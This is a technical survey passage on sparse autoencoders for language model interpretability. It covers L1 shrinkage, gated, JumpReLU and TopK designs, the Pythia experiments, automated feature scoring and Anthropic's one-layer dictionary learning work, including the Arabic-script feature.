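The loss $(2 - x)^2 + x$ has derivative $-2(2 - x) + 1$, which is zero at $x = 1.5$. The loss there is 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75, compared with 2 at the correct answer, $x = 2$. The autoencoder therefore minimizes its loss by underestimating the value, because this reduces the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error.

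For a true strength $g$ and a penalty coefficient $\lambda$, the estimated strength that minimizes the loss is $g - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. The penalty therefore subtracts the same amount from every active feature, and weak features lose the largest share of their strength. With $\lambda = 1$, a strength of 10 becomes 9.5, a strength of 1 becomes 0.5, and a strength of 0.4 becomes 0. Researchers call this effect shrinkage, and statisticians already knew it from the Lasso, a form of regression with the same penalty.

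The MMCS results did not reveal the problem because cosine similarity compares only directions, so an autoencoder can score 1 while getting the strength of every feature wrong. The strengths matter when putting the reconstruction back into a language model or comparing how active a feature is on different inputs.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) measured the effect directly by keeping the features that a trained autoencoder had selected for each input and readjusting only their strengths to minimise the reconstruction error. For an autoencoder with an L1 penalty, this closed 91% of the reconstruction gap and raised the strengths by nearly a quarter on average.

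Rescaling the strengths after training fixes only part of the damage. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) pointed out that an encoder both detects which features are present and estimates how strong they are, and that only detection needs a sparsity penalty. They therefore split the encoder into a gate that switches each feature on or off and a second path that estimates its strength, and applied the L1 penalty only to the gate.

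A switch that jumps from 0 to 1 provides no gradient for training. The researchers solved this by penalising the numbers that feed into the switches and adding a loss term that measures how well those numbers reconstruct the input by themselves. Each training step then takes about 50% more computation, so they compared their gated autoencoders with ordinary ones that had 50% more features.

On language models with up to 7 billion parameters, the gated autoencoders typically needed half as many active features as ordinary ones for similar reconstruction quality. Shrinkage essentially disappeared where the researchers measured it. In blinded ratings, people found the gated features about as interpretable as the ordinary ones.

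Rajamanoharan and colleagues then took an ordinary autoencoder, froze its directions and corrected only its estimates of strength. This removed the shrinkage too, but closed only a small part of the performance gap. The penalty must therefore worsen the directions as well as shrink the strengths, and rescaling cannot fix the directions. One way the penalty could worsen them is by merging features that tend to occur together.

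In the gated design, the encoder's two paths share most of their weights, which makes the encoder equivalent to an ordinary one with a different activation function, called JumpReLU. JumpReLU outputs zero below a threshold and leaves the input unchanged above it. An ordinary ReLU needs a bias of −1 to output zero for inputs below 1, and that bias also turns an input of 3 into 2. JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 still outputs 3. Later JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold for each feature.

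A TopK autoencoder needs no penalty because it keeps only the $k$ largest strengths on each input and sets the rest to zero. When *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* readjusted the strengths in a TopK autoencoder, their average did not change, as expected if nothing had been pushing them down. The drawbacks are that every input gets the same number of features, however complex it is, and that many features can end up dead. A variant called BatchTopK relaxes the per-input limit by choosing the largest strengths across a batch of inputs.

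### Harder synthetic tests

Conjecture's synthetic data had only twice as many features as dimensions, while autoencoders for language models now often have dictionaries with at least 32 times as many entries as the space has dimensions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. They gave each autoencoder the correct dictionary size and the correct average number of active features, which nobody could do for a real model.

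Korznikov and colleagues tested four modern designs: TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which organises its features in a hierarchy. When every feature in the synthetic data was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none, even though their reconstructions captured about two thirds of the variation in the data. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any learned direction. They suggest that TopK did better because its strict limit on the number of active features per input leaves less room for alternative solutions.

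When some features were much rarer than others, as they probably are in language, TopK's recovery fell to 43% of the features, and the other three designs recovered 7–9%. All four captured about 71% of the variation. Almost all the features they found were among the most common, because a rare feature contributes little to the reconstruction error.

The results don't contradict Conjecture's, because the new test was harder in two ways. It had 32 features per dimension instead of 2, and the number of active features was 20% of the number of dimensions, compared with about 2% in the original data. It also left out the L1 autoencoder that Conjecture had used. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) suggests that the difference in sparsity matters a great deal. In both its theory and its synthetic tests, autoencoders generally failed to recover all the features unless these were extremely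 sparse. How well the 2022 result applies to a language model therefore depends on how many of the model's features are active at once, which nobody has been able to measure without first finding the features.

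## Sparse autoencoders on pretrained Pythia models

Conjecture's researchers had tried sparse autoencoders only on language models they had trained themselves, and had not compared the features with anything simpler. In the summer of 2023, a small independent group tested sparse autoencoders on pretrained models and made such comparisons. Two of its members, Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs (who also publishes as Logan Smith), had already reproduced Conjecture's results on synthetic data in *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, where they described plans to continue with small transformers, automated scoring and larger models. Lee Sharkey, who had worked on the original Conjecture report, became a co-author, as did Aidan Ewart and Robert Huben. The group posted results on the forum LessWrong as they came in, including some that later changed.

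### From a tiny transformer to Pythia

Cunningham (2023), in *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers*, described a six-layer model with a 32-dimensional residual stream and 128 neurons in each MLP layer. The group trained dictionaries of different sizes on one MLP layer and looked for each feature's closest match in a larger dictionary. Some features had an almost exact match, while the best match for the others had a cosine similarity of around 0.3, about what random directions would give. In a dictionary of 512 entries, most features had a near-exact match. In a dictionary of 2,048 entries, most features had no such match, and many of those never activated, but the total number of matched features was higher. Conjecture had reported an average over all the features, which does not show this split.

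The matched features were spread across about as many neurons as random directions were. Cunningham calculated how many neurons each direction effectively involved, on a scale from 1 for a single neuron to 128 for an even spread over the whole layer. The matched features averaged 85 and random directions 82. This was surprising because, under some models of superposition, a feature should use only a few neurons so that the nonlinearity can filter out interference.

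Riggs then studied Pythia-70M, the smallest of the pretrained models that Gurnee and colleagues had probed. Its six layers are numbered from 0, and each MLP layer has 2,048 neurons. In *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs (2023) examined one feature of the layer 2 MLP in detail. The feature fired on the dollar sign that opens a formula in LaTeX, a typesetting language, but not on the one that closes it.

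Riggs sampled text from across the feature's range of activations, which avoids judging it only by its strongest examples. The feature activated strongly on LaTeX, reaching 5, and weakly, at 0.14, on the dollar sign in a phrase about a "$100 billion tariff". Riggs also put each token in the vocabulary in front of "for all $". Only 97 tokens lowered the activation, and those that lowered it most had to do with money. The feature involved between 3 and 80 neurons, depending on the threshold.

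That is good evidence for one feature. The figure of 600 is much less certain, because Riggs checked only about 70 features, at roughly two minutes each, and chose those on which two dictionaries agreed most closely. Riggs also looked for the tokens that a feature's direction promoted in the model's output, but the results were nonsense, even for the dollar sign.

### The residual stream and tied weights

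The effects became much clearer when Riggs (2023) trained on the residual stream instead. *Really Strong Features Found in Residual Stream* reported more than 3,000 features after layer 2. Most responded to a single word or to a few related ones, such as "not" and "'t", but some depended on context. One responded to the format of posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and its activation fell sharply when Riggs deleted the opening "Q". Another responded to titles with capitalised words. Removing this feature lowered the log-probability of "Of" in one title by 4, making the word about 55 times less likely.

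There was a theoretical reason to expect this improvement, since the storage task in *Toy Models of Superposition* resembles the residual stream more than an MLP layer. But the move also changed what the dictionary was compared against. The residual stream has no privileged basis, so its coordinates are a weaker baseline than the neurons of an MLP layer.

For the residual stream, the group used an autoencoder with tied weights, in which the encoder and decoder share one matrix $M$:

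$$c = \text{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^T c$$

Each row of $M$ has length 1 and is used both to detect a feature and to reconstruct it. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, the group's September 2023 paper, gives three reasons for using the same vector for both. The researchers expected the detection and reconstruction directions to be nearly the same anyway. Sharing one vector also halves the memory the autoencoder needs and leaves no doubt about which vector is the feature.

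Tying the weights makes the encoder less flexible. In the earlier two-neuron example, academic citations had the direction (1, 0) and HTTP requests had (0.6, 0.8). An HTTP request of strength 5 produces the activations (3, 4). An untied encoder can detect citations with the weights (1, −0.75), which give zero on this input. A tied encoder has to use (1, 0), which gives 3, so it needs a bias of −3 to output zero, and with that bias it also misses every citation weaker than 3. With hundreds of dimensions, directions overlap much less and the problem shrinks. Cunningham and colleagues found that tying the weights didn't reduce performance on the residual stream but did reduce it somewhat on MLP layers.

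Training each autoencoder took 5 to 50 million activation vectors and less than an hour on a single GPU.

### How a language model scores a feature

Inspecting features by hand takes too long to compare thousands of them, and a researcher who hopes the method works may be a generous judge. The group borrowed a procedure that OpenAI had published in May 2023 for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers of 6,400 MLP neurons each. It uses two further language models:

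1. Run the model on many short pieces of text, each 64 tokens long, and record the neuron's activation on every token.
2. Show GPT-4 five of the pieces on which the neuron fired most strongly, with the activations, and ask for a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give a second language model the explanation and some new text, and have it predict the neuron's activation on each token.
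4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted activations and the real ones. This is the neuron's score.

Suppose a neuron's activations on "the lawyer went to the court" are (0, 10, 0, 0, 0, 8), and its explanation is "legal terms". If the second model predicts (0, 5, 0, 0, 0, 5), the correlation is 0.99, because correlation ignores overall scale. If it misses "court" and predicts (0, 5, 0, 0, 0, 0), the correlation drops to 0.73. An explanation that doesn't help predict the activations scores around zero.

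OpenAI's researchers also tried replacing a neuron's activations with those predicted from its explanation and measuring how much the model's output changed. This tests the explanation more directly but takes more compute, and they found correlation a reasonable substitute, according to *Automated Interpretability*, a set of university course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024).

OpenAI scored explanations for all 307,200 neurons. The vast majority scored poorly, with an average of 0.147 in layer 10 and lower scores in deeper layers and larger models. More than 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, but most of those neurons were not very interesting. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) later reported an average of about 0.12 for random neurons with OpenAI's original prompt, using GPT-4 to explain the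 neurons and GPT-3.5 to predict their activations.

A low score could mean that the neuron has no simple meaning or that GPT-4 failed to find it. One of OpenAI's experiments suggests that low scores were due in large part to using neurons as the unit. The researchers started from random directions in layer 10 and alternated between asking for an explanation and adjusting the direction to better fit the resulting predictions. Atkinson and Feucht report that the directions found this way had an average score of 0.718, higher than about 98.5% of neurons. Some of that increase was guaranteed because the search optimised the score, and the directions were found in isolation, so they need not add up to the layer's activity. A sparse autoencoder is not trained on the score, so a high score for its features is more informative.

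Even good scores deserve some caution. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that scored at least 0.8 and found that the neurons fired on only 64% of the phrases the explanations covered.

### A misleading tie

For the Pythia features, the group kept GPT-4 as the explainer but used GPT-3.5 for the predictions, because the scoring method needs token probabilities that OpenAI's public interface did not provide for GPT-4. The predictions covered ten pieces of text, five on which the feature fired strongly and five chosen at random from those where its activation varied at all. The cost limited the comparison to between 40 and 150 features per method. (*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, published in 2025, introduced cheaper ways of scoring.)

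Cunningham (2023), in *Autointerpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives*, reported the first results in July. In an MLP layer of Pythia-70M, the dictionary features clearly outscored both neurons and random directions. One feature scored 0.38 with an explanation about dollar signs. The feature also fired on "£" and "€", so a broader explanation would probably have scored higher.

Cunningham then tested whether the dictionary features scored higher than neurons only because of their bias. This bias is almost always negative and silences weak, noisy activations, while a plain neuron has no such filter. The features still scored higher after Cunningham removed the bias, and giving random directions a similar bias did not noticeably improve their scores. The advantage therefore came at least partly from the features' directions.

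In the residual stream, the features scored only as well as the individual coordinates, which was strange because the coordinates were not supposed to mean anything. Some coordinates stay high throughout a whole piece of text, such as one made up mostly of numbers. Suppose a coordinate alternates between 8 and 10 in the five pieces where it is strongest and is zero in five random pieces. Predicting 9 for every token in the first group and zero in the second gives a correlation of 0.99 but explains none of the variation within a piece. When Cunningham scored the two groups separately, the dictionary features did better on both.

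### The comparison with PCA and ICA

The September paper extended the comparison to every layer of Pythia-70M's residual stream, with 150 features from each method and dictionaries twice as large as the stream's 512 dimensions. Besides the coordinates and random directions, it included two older methods of choosing directions. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Independent component analysis (ICA) searches for directions whose activations are as statistically independent as possible. Neither method can find more directions than the space has dimensions.

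The dictionary features scored far higher than all four alternatives in the early layers, but their advantage shrank with depth. By layer 4 they scored about the same as ICA, and in the last layer they were hardly better than the other methods.

The first five features in the dictionary for layer 1, whose order is arbitrary, give a better sense of what such scores mean than the averages do:

| GPT-4's explanation, shortened | Score |
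|---|---|
| parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| the letter "W" and words that begin with it | 0.55 |
| the number 5, and more weakly personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

These five scores average about 0.31. The highest score went to a feature whose explanation lists unrelated things, so a good score does not guarantee that a feature is monosemantic. The feature for legal terms has a tidy explanation that predicts its activations poorly.

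Cunningham and colleagues tested several other explanations for the advantage. Using only random pieces of text lowered all the scores, as OpenAI had also found, but the dictionary features stayed ahead, especially in the early layers. Keeping only the strongest few PCA and ICA directions on each token, to match the dictionary's sparsity, closed only a small part of the gap. The coordinates had beaten random directions in July but no longer did, possibly because the researchers now replaced the negative activations of both with zeros.

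The ICA comparison is somewhat uneven. The group had no version of ICA that ran on a GPU, and according to their announcement, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions*, they trained ICA on 10 to 50 times less data than the autoencoders. More data might have improved its results, but it still could not have found more than 512 directions.

The decline with depth has at least two possible explanations. The autoencoders may have worked less well in later layers. Or the features there may have been as meaningful as the early ones but harder to explain from the text that activates them, which was all GPT-4 was given, because late features often matter for the token they predict. The second explanation has some support. OpenAI's neurons also scored worse in deeper layers, and the researchers found a feature for closing parentheses in the last layer by looking at its effects.

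A result in the paper's appendix matters more for the superposition hypothesis. Features from dictionaries with half as many features as the residual stream has dimensions were about as interpretable as features from larger dictionaries. The larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations more accurately, so they did explain more. But the interpretability scores alone show that sparse directions are easier to interpret than the alternatives, and they would have looked much the same if the stream contained fewer features than dimensions.

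### Editing the answer to a sentence

A feature could have a clear meaning and still play no part in what the model does. To check whether the features affected the model's output, the researchers used a task called indirect object identification. Given "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", a model should continue with "Bob". They tested how few features they had to change to make the model answer as if the sentence had said "Vanessa" instead of "Bob".

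They ran Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, on both sentences and recorded the features in the residual stream at layer 11. They then ran the original sentence again, giving some features the strengths they had had on the altered one. If $c_j$ is a feature's strength on the original sentence, $\bar{c}_j$ its strength on the altered one and $f_j$ its direction, the edited vector at each token is

$$x' = x + \sum_{j \in F} (\bar{c}_j - c_j)\, f_j$$

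where $F$ is the set of features they chose to change. They measured success by the KL divergence between the edited model's predictions and its predictions for the altered sentence, which is zero when the two are identical. To decide which features to change first, they used an existing algorithm that ranks features by their effect on this measure, averaged over 50 examples. They did the same with PCA directions.

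The dictionary achieved the same reduction in divergence as PCA by changing fewer features, and the total change was smaller. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, so it seems to come from sparsity and not just from using an autoencoder.

Unlike PCA, the dictionary could not reproduce the target predictions exactly. Changing every PCA direction replaces the whole vector, but changing every dictionary feature leaves behind the part of the original vector that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The divergence therefore never reached zero, and it stopped at a higher level for sparser dictionaries. The comparison also covered only one simple task, and PCA was the only established method tested. The result shows that the features carry information the model uses, but it gives little evidence of how they would compare with ICA directions or with neurons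 in an MLP layer.

### An apostrophe and a closing parenthesis

The researchers also traced a few features from the text that activates them to their effects on the output. Feature 556 fires mostly on apostrophes, and weakly on similar punctuation. Removing it most reduced the logit of the token "s", which often follows an apostrophe, as in "let's". Other features fired on apostrophes in different contexts, one in words like "I'll" and another in words like "don't". The residual stream coordinate that best represented apostrophes responded to them mainly at high activations, and to many other things at medium and low activations.

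The researchers found feature 556 by writing a sentence with an apostrophe and looking for features that fired on the apostrophe. This example therefore shows that clean features exist, but not how common they are.

They traced the origins of a last-layer feature whose direction raises the logits of various closing parentheses. They sampled 20 contexts in which the feature was at least half as active as its maximum, removed each feature of the previous layer in turn, and noted which removals weakened it most. They then repeated the procedure on those features, which produced a tree running back through the layers. The earlier features respond to situations that come before a closing parenthesis, such as a date or an acronym inside the brackets.

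The contexts all came from the upper half of the feature's activation range, so the tree may leave out the causes of the feature's weaker activations. The tree also shows which features affect one another, but not how the layers in between compute one from the other. The researchers tried to work out the connections from the model's weights instead, by passing a layer 4 feature through the next MLP layer and comparing the result with the features of layer 5. They found nothing meaningful.

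### Lost information, no clear stopping point and dead features

The abstract of the version published at ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference, says the work shows "it is possible to resolve superposition in language models", but the paper's measurements support a weaker claim.

When the researchers replaced the residual stream at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the dictionary's reconstruction of it, the model's perplexity on general text rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and a perplexity of 25 corresponds to guessing evenly among 25 tokens. The dictionary had lost information that the model needs to predict ordinary text. This is a serious gap for enumerative safety, which requires a complete list of features, because the missing part could contain anything. The researchers answered "No" in their announcement to the question of whether they had found all the features.

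Some of this loss probably came from the training method. In preliminary work on GPT-2 small, the group trained an autoencoder directly to preserve the model's predictions, and perplexity rose by only 2.6. If better training never eliminates the rest of the loss, some of the model's information may not be stored as sparse directions, and superposition would explain only some of its features.

A second difficulty is choosing how sparse the dictionary should be. On synthetic data, Conjecture could look for a sudden jump in the reconstruction error. On Pythia, raising the sparsity penalty smoothly reduced the number of active features and worsened the reconstruction, with no bend or "knee" in the curve to mark a correct setting. Cunningham and colleagues took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to split the activations into sparse parts, though they said confirming it would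 take many more experiments. If they are right, a dictionary is one of several useful descriptions of a layer, and "resolving" superposition cannot mean recovering a single true list of features.

The method worked least well in the MLP layers, where polysemantic neurons had been the original problem. The features there were still often more interpretable than neurons, but many were dead. In one dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half of the features were active enough to score, so there were fewer usable features than neurons. Results were better in early layers, and using separate encoder and decoder matrices kept more features alive. Many features died even without the sparsity penalty, so the penalty was not the only cause. The researchers argued that the nonlinearity leaves much of the activation space empty, so a feature can easily get stuck pointing toward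 a region where activations almost never fall.

In the residual stream, dictionaries could grow to at least four times the number of dimensions before features began to die, so the evidence for more features than dimensions comes from there. In the middle and later MLP layers, however, the group had not yet found a working dictionary with more features than the layer had neurons. They planned to try restarting dead features during training.

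## Dictionary learning on a one-layer transformer

The Pythia group had struggled most with MLP layers, where they often got fewer usable features than there were neurons. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic were working on the same problem with a much smaller model and far more data. Their October 2023 paper, *Towards Monosemanticity*, decomposed an MLP layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features, about nine in ten of which stayed in use.

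### The model and its dictionaries

The transformer has one attention layer, one MLP layer with ReLU neurons, and a residual stream of 128 dimensions. *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, by a member of the Pythia group, estimates that it has about 200,000 parameters, excluding those that turn tokens into vectors and back. Pythia-70M has 19 million by the same count.

Anthropic's researchers had already reverse engineered one-layer transformers without MLP layers, so a one-layer transformer with an MLP layer was the simplest language model they could not explain. Bricken and colleagues expected such a small model to have fewer features than a large one, so a dictionary that took little compute to train might cover most of them. The model was also small enough to train on 100 billion tokens, far more than its size called for, and they hoped the extra training would make its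 features cleaner.

Another advantage of a single layer is that, as in the one-layer SoLU model, almost nothing happens between the MLP layer and the logits. Setting aside the LayerNorm, and writing $W_U$ for the matrix that produces the logits, a feature with direction $d_i$ and strength $f_i$ changes them by about

$$\Delta\,\text{logits} \approx f_i \cdot W_U W_{out}\, d_i$$

The vector $W_U W_{out}\, d_i$ contains the feature's logit weights, one for each token in the vocabulary. If a token's logit weight is 0.5 and the feature's strength is 6, the token's logit rises by 3, which makes the token about 20 times as likely relative to tokens that the feature doesn't affect. Riggs had tried to read the effects of an MLP feature in Pythia-70M this way and got nonsense, possibly because later layers process the MLP's output.

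The results are less general because the model's last steps are nearly linear, which makes it an easy case for a method that assumes features are directions. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that the findings might not carry over to deeper models, though they were somewhat reassured by the Pythia results.

To train the autoencoders, the researchers ran the transformer on 40 million passages, collected the MLP activation vectors for 250 tokens from each, and shuffled them. Training used about 8 billion of these vectors, each only once, compared with around 10 million in the Pythia work. The researchers judged, subjectively, that more data made the features "sharper" and easier to interpret. The dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 features, or 1 to 256 times the number of neurons. The largest had about 134 million weights, roughly 1,000 times as many as the transformer's MLP layer.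 Most of the detailed results come from the dictionary with 4,096 features.

The researchers also trained a second transformer on the same data from a different random starting point, then trained a matching set of dictionaries on its activations. Features that appeared in both transformers would be less likely to be accidents of one training run.

Bricken and colleagues' autoencoder had the same form as Conjecture's, except that it subtracted a learned offset from the activations before encoding and added it back after decoding. Unlike the Pythia group, they did not tie the encoder's weights to the decoder's. When two features had similar decoder directions, their encoder directions differed more, which helped the autoencoder distinguish them. Neel Nanda also found that features' encoder and decoder directions differed when he repeated the study on another one-layer model, with 2,048 neurons.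 In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, he reported a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between the two.

### Why they set aside the classical algorithms

Researchers in signal processing had developed good dictionary learning algorithms long before anyone applied autoencoders to language models. Two well-known ones, K-SVD and MOD, first hold the dictionary fixed and look for the best sparse combination of its directions for each data vector. They then hold those combinations fixed, improve the directions, and repeat.

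Finding the best combination is the hard part. There are nearly $10^{16}$ ways to choose 5 directions from a dictionary of 4,096, and no known method finds the best choice quickly in every case. The algorithms therefore take shortcuts, such as repeatedly picking the direction that best matches the unexplained part of the vector. They still have to search separately for every vector, which a sparse autoencoder avoids.

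Anthropic's researchers first tried the classical approach. Their *Circuits Updates* (2023), a set of informal notes from May, describes tests on artificial sparse data compressed into 32 dimensions. They ran a method close to MOD with dictionaries of various sizes, and estimated how much information it would take to write down each dictionary and all the feature strengths. A larger dictionary takes more information to describe, but it may allow sparser strengths, which take less. The trade-off between information and reconstruction error was best when the dictionary had exactly the true number of features. The researchers hoped to see the same pattern in real activations, which would be good evidence that there were "real features" to find.

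At that point, Bricken and colleagues found sparse autoencoders more fragile than the classical methods and more sensitive to their settings. They switched to autoencoders anyway, for two reasons. An autoencoder could easily handle billions of data points, which they thought necessary to find the features of a model trained on varied text. They also worried that the classical methods might be "too strong" and could recover features that the model itself has no way to use.

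An autoencoder's encoder has nearly the same form as the first half of an MLP layer, so it should be able to recover roughly what a layer could. This matters because some facts can be worked out from a layer's activations only by a long search. The next layer applies just a matrix multiplication and a simple nonlinearity, so it can't carry out that search, and those facts don't affect what the model does. A dictionary that included them would show what an outside observer could deduce from the activations, rather than what the model uses, which is what interpretability researchers want to know.

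Later work has weakened the argument from scale. *DB-KSVD* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) reworked K-SVD to avoid repeating calculations and update many directions in parallel, which cut its running time from weeks to minutes. The new version handled millions of samples with thousands of dimensions. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, it was competitive with sparse autoencoders on six benchmark measures.

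Millions of samples is still about a thousand times fewer than Anthropic used. *LLM Inference in a Flash!* (2026) describes K-SVD and MOD as often requiring too much computation to be practical for language-model activations. Valentin and colleagues took the similar scores as a sign that autoencoders find strong solutions. But similar scores could also mean that the two methods share a weakness, and Korznikov and colleagues found that several modern autoencoders missed most of the known features in synthetic data.

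The worry that a method could be too strong is harder to test. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved that a simple encoder cannot recover every sparse combination of features, even when a better algorithm could. The encoder may have thousands of outputs, but before the nonlinearity they can vary in only as many independent ways as the input has dimensions. When they trained more powerful encoders on GPT-2 activations, the features were more interpretable.

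So a simple encoder misses some features that people would find meaningful. The original worry remains, because the model may be unable to use a feature that people can easily interpret. To settle it, one would have to test whether the features the simple encoder misses affect the model's output.

### Restarting dead features

If a feature stops firing on the training data, it also stops receiving any signal that could improve it, so it usually stays dead. Many of the Pythia group's MLP features died in this way. Bricken and colleagues dealt with the problem by restarting dead features four times, at steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 of a training run that lasted 1 million steps:

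1. They listed the features that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps.
2. They measured the autoencoder's loss on 819,200 activation vectors.
3. For each dead feature, they picked one of these vectors at random, with a probability proportional to the square of its loss, and pointed the feature's dictionary direction along it.
4. They pointed the feature's encoder weights the same way but made them small, a fifth of the average length for live features, and set its bias to zero.

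A restarted feature therefore begins on an input that the dictionary handles badly. Its small encoder weights make it fire weakly at first, so it doesn't disturb the features that already work. But each restart caused a sudden jump in the loss, and restarting too often made training fail.

Of the 4,096 features in the main dictionary, 168 never fired on a sample of 100 million tokens. Another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million and were almost never interpretable. Bricken and colleagues excluded both groups from their later analyses, leaving 3,636 features, about seven per neuron.

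The very rare features were a much bigger problem in larger dictionaries. In Nanda's replication, about 60% of 16,384 features fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and nearly all of these had almost the same encoder direction. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports that very rare features made up most of the features in very wide autoencoders, and concludes that the L1 penalty had suppressed them before they learned a useful direction. Their shared encoder direction acted as an extra negative bias that kept them from firing. A wide dictionary may therefore have found far fewer features than it has entries.

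### The Arabic-script feature

Bricken and colleagues studied four features in detail, choosing ones that they could check automatically. The best example is a feature that responds to Arabic script, which is used to write Arabic, Farsi, Urdu and other languages. The script's characters have their own ranges in Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, so a computer can estimate how likely a piece of text is to be in Arabic script.

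Only 0.13% of the training tokens are in Arabic script, but they make up 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5. The feature is therefore not specific to Arabic script when it is weakly active, but weak activations affect the output less because a feature's effect on the logits is proportional to its activation.

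The feature also misses some Arabic text. In a random sample, it failed to fire on the prefix "al-" ("the") five times, and another Arabic feature fired instead each time. The tokenizer splits many Arabic characters into two tokens, and the feature fires only on the second, while another feature fires on the first. Across 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature and the automatic test for Arabic script was 0.74.

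These results might only show that the autoencoder had found a pattern in the text. To test whether the model uses the feature, the researchers looked at the feature's effect on the output, which was not used to train the autoencoder. Most of the feature's logit weights are close to zero, but a separate group of tokens with high weights consists of Arabic characters and parts of them. When the researchers removed the feature from the activations, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters and slightly better at predicting a full stop, which Arabic text shares with other scripts. When they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, which it would normally continue, and held the feature at its highest observed value, the model produced Arabic text instead.

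Next, they checked whether the autoencoder had simply found an Arabic neuron. Among the 20 strongest examples for every neuron in the layer, they found just one piece of Arabic text, which belonged to a neuron that mostly fired on English. The neuron whose activity best matched the feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic was only a small part. Someone studying the neurons one at a time would not have noticed that the layer represents Arabic script.

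The feature's direction has coefficients of at least 0.1 in magnitude on 27 neurons, and the three largest are negative. A random direction in 512 dimensions would have about 12 coefficients that large, so the feature is more concentrated than a random direction but far from being confined to a single neuron. This seems typical, since Nanda found that about 4% of features were mostly on one neuron, 4% were on two to ten, and 92% were spread more widely. He could not rule out that the true features involve fewer neurons and that the autoencoder had added noise.

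Finally, the researchers looked for the feature in the second transformer. The closest match also responded to Arabic script, and the two features' activations had a correlation of 0.91.

They repeated these checks for features that respond to DNA sequences, base64 strings and Hebrew:

| Feature | Correlation with an automatic test for the context | Correlation with the closest feature in the second model |
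|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| DNA sequences | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |
| Hebrew | 0.55 | 0.92 |

Some of the lower correlations are probably due to flaws in the tests rather than in the features. The base64 test also accepts hexadecimal strings, which have a separate feature. The DNA test accepts only unbroken strings of A, T, C and G, but the feature also fires on sequences with spaces and on the characters "5'-", which often come just before a sequence.

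Features can also influence one another through the text the model writes. One feature fires on words in capitals and makes an underscore more likely, while another fires on underscores and makes words in capitals more likely. By alternating, they let the model write variable names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE. In a larger dictionary, the researchers found a chain of features that reproduced part of a standard software licence, each firing on one step of the phrase and predicting the next. The researchers were surprised to find anything so specific in a model with 512 neurons.

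### Rating the rest of the dictionary

A few features chosen because they are easy to check may not be typical of the rest of the dictionary, so Bricken and colleagues asked a rater to score randomly chosen features and neurons without knowing which were which. To avoid the weakness of the SoLU ratings, they divided each unit's range of activations into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from all of them.

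The rater formed an interpretation of the unit and then scored it out of 14, with up to 3 points for confidence in the interpretation, 5 for how well it fitted the tokens that activated the unit, 3 for how well it fitted the tokens the unit made more likely, and 3 for how specific the interpretation was. The rater scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons.

The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not suggest what it represented. The median feature interval scored 12. Bricken and colleagues considered anything above 8 quite interpretable, though they called this cutoff very subjective. Intervals with stronger activations fitted the interpretations better than those with weaker ones. The researchers suggested that some dictionary directions might be at a slight angle to the true ones, so unrelated text would weakly activate those features.

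The gap is far too large to come from small differences in judgement, but one person, Adam Jermyn, gave all the scores, and he was an author of the paper and had helped write the scoring rules. Although he scored blind, someone familiar with features and neurons could often have told them apart, because on random text features were inactive on 88% of tokens on average and neurons on only 54%. In an independent check on the other one-layer model, Nanda found that six of the first eight features he looked at, excluding very rare ones, seemed interpretable.

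For a larger comparison, Bricken and colleagues used OpenAI's automated scoring procedure, as the Pythia group had. Anthropic's model Claude 2 wrote an explanation of each unit and predicted its activations on 60 new pieces of text, each nine tokens long. These included weak activations as well as strong ones. Claude predicted the activations of features considerably better than those of neurons.

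The size of that advantage depends on the choice of text. Most features fire on between one token in a thousand and one in a million, so the researchers had to include many examples where the feature was active. When they weighted the examples by how common each kind is in ordinary text, many features' scores fell almost to zero, while the neurons' scores changed less. This weighting counts mostly tokens where the feature is inactive, so an explanation that predicts even a few false activations scores badly. The explanations were good enough to predict a feature's activity on selected text, but often not precise enough to pick out the rare tokens that activate it. Automated scores also favour simple features, and features from a copy of the model with shuffled weights had an even higher median score.

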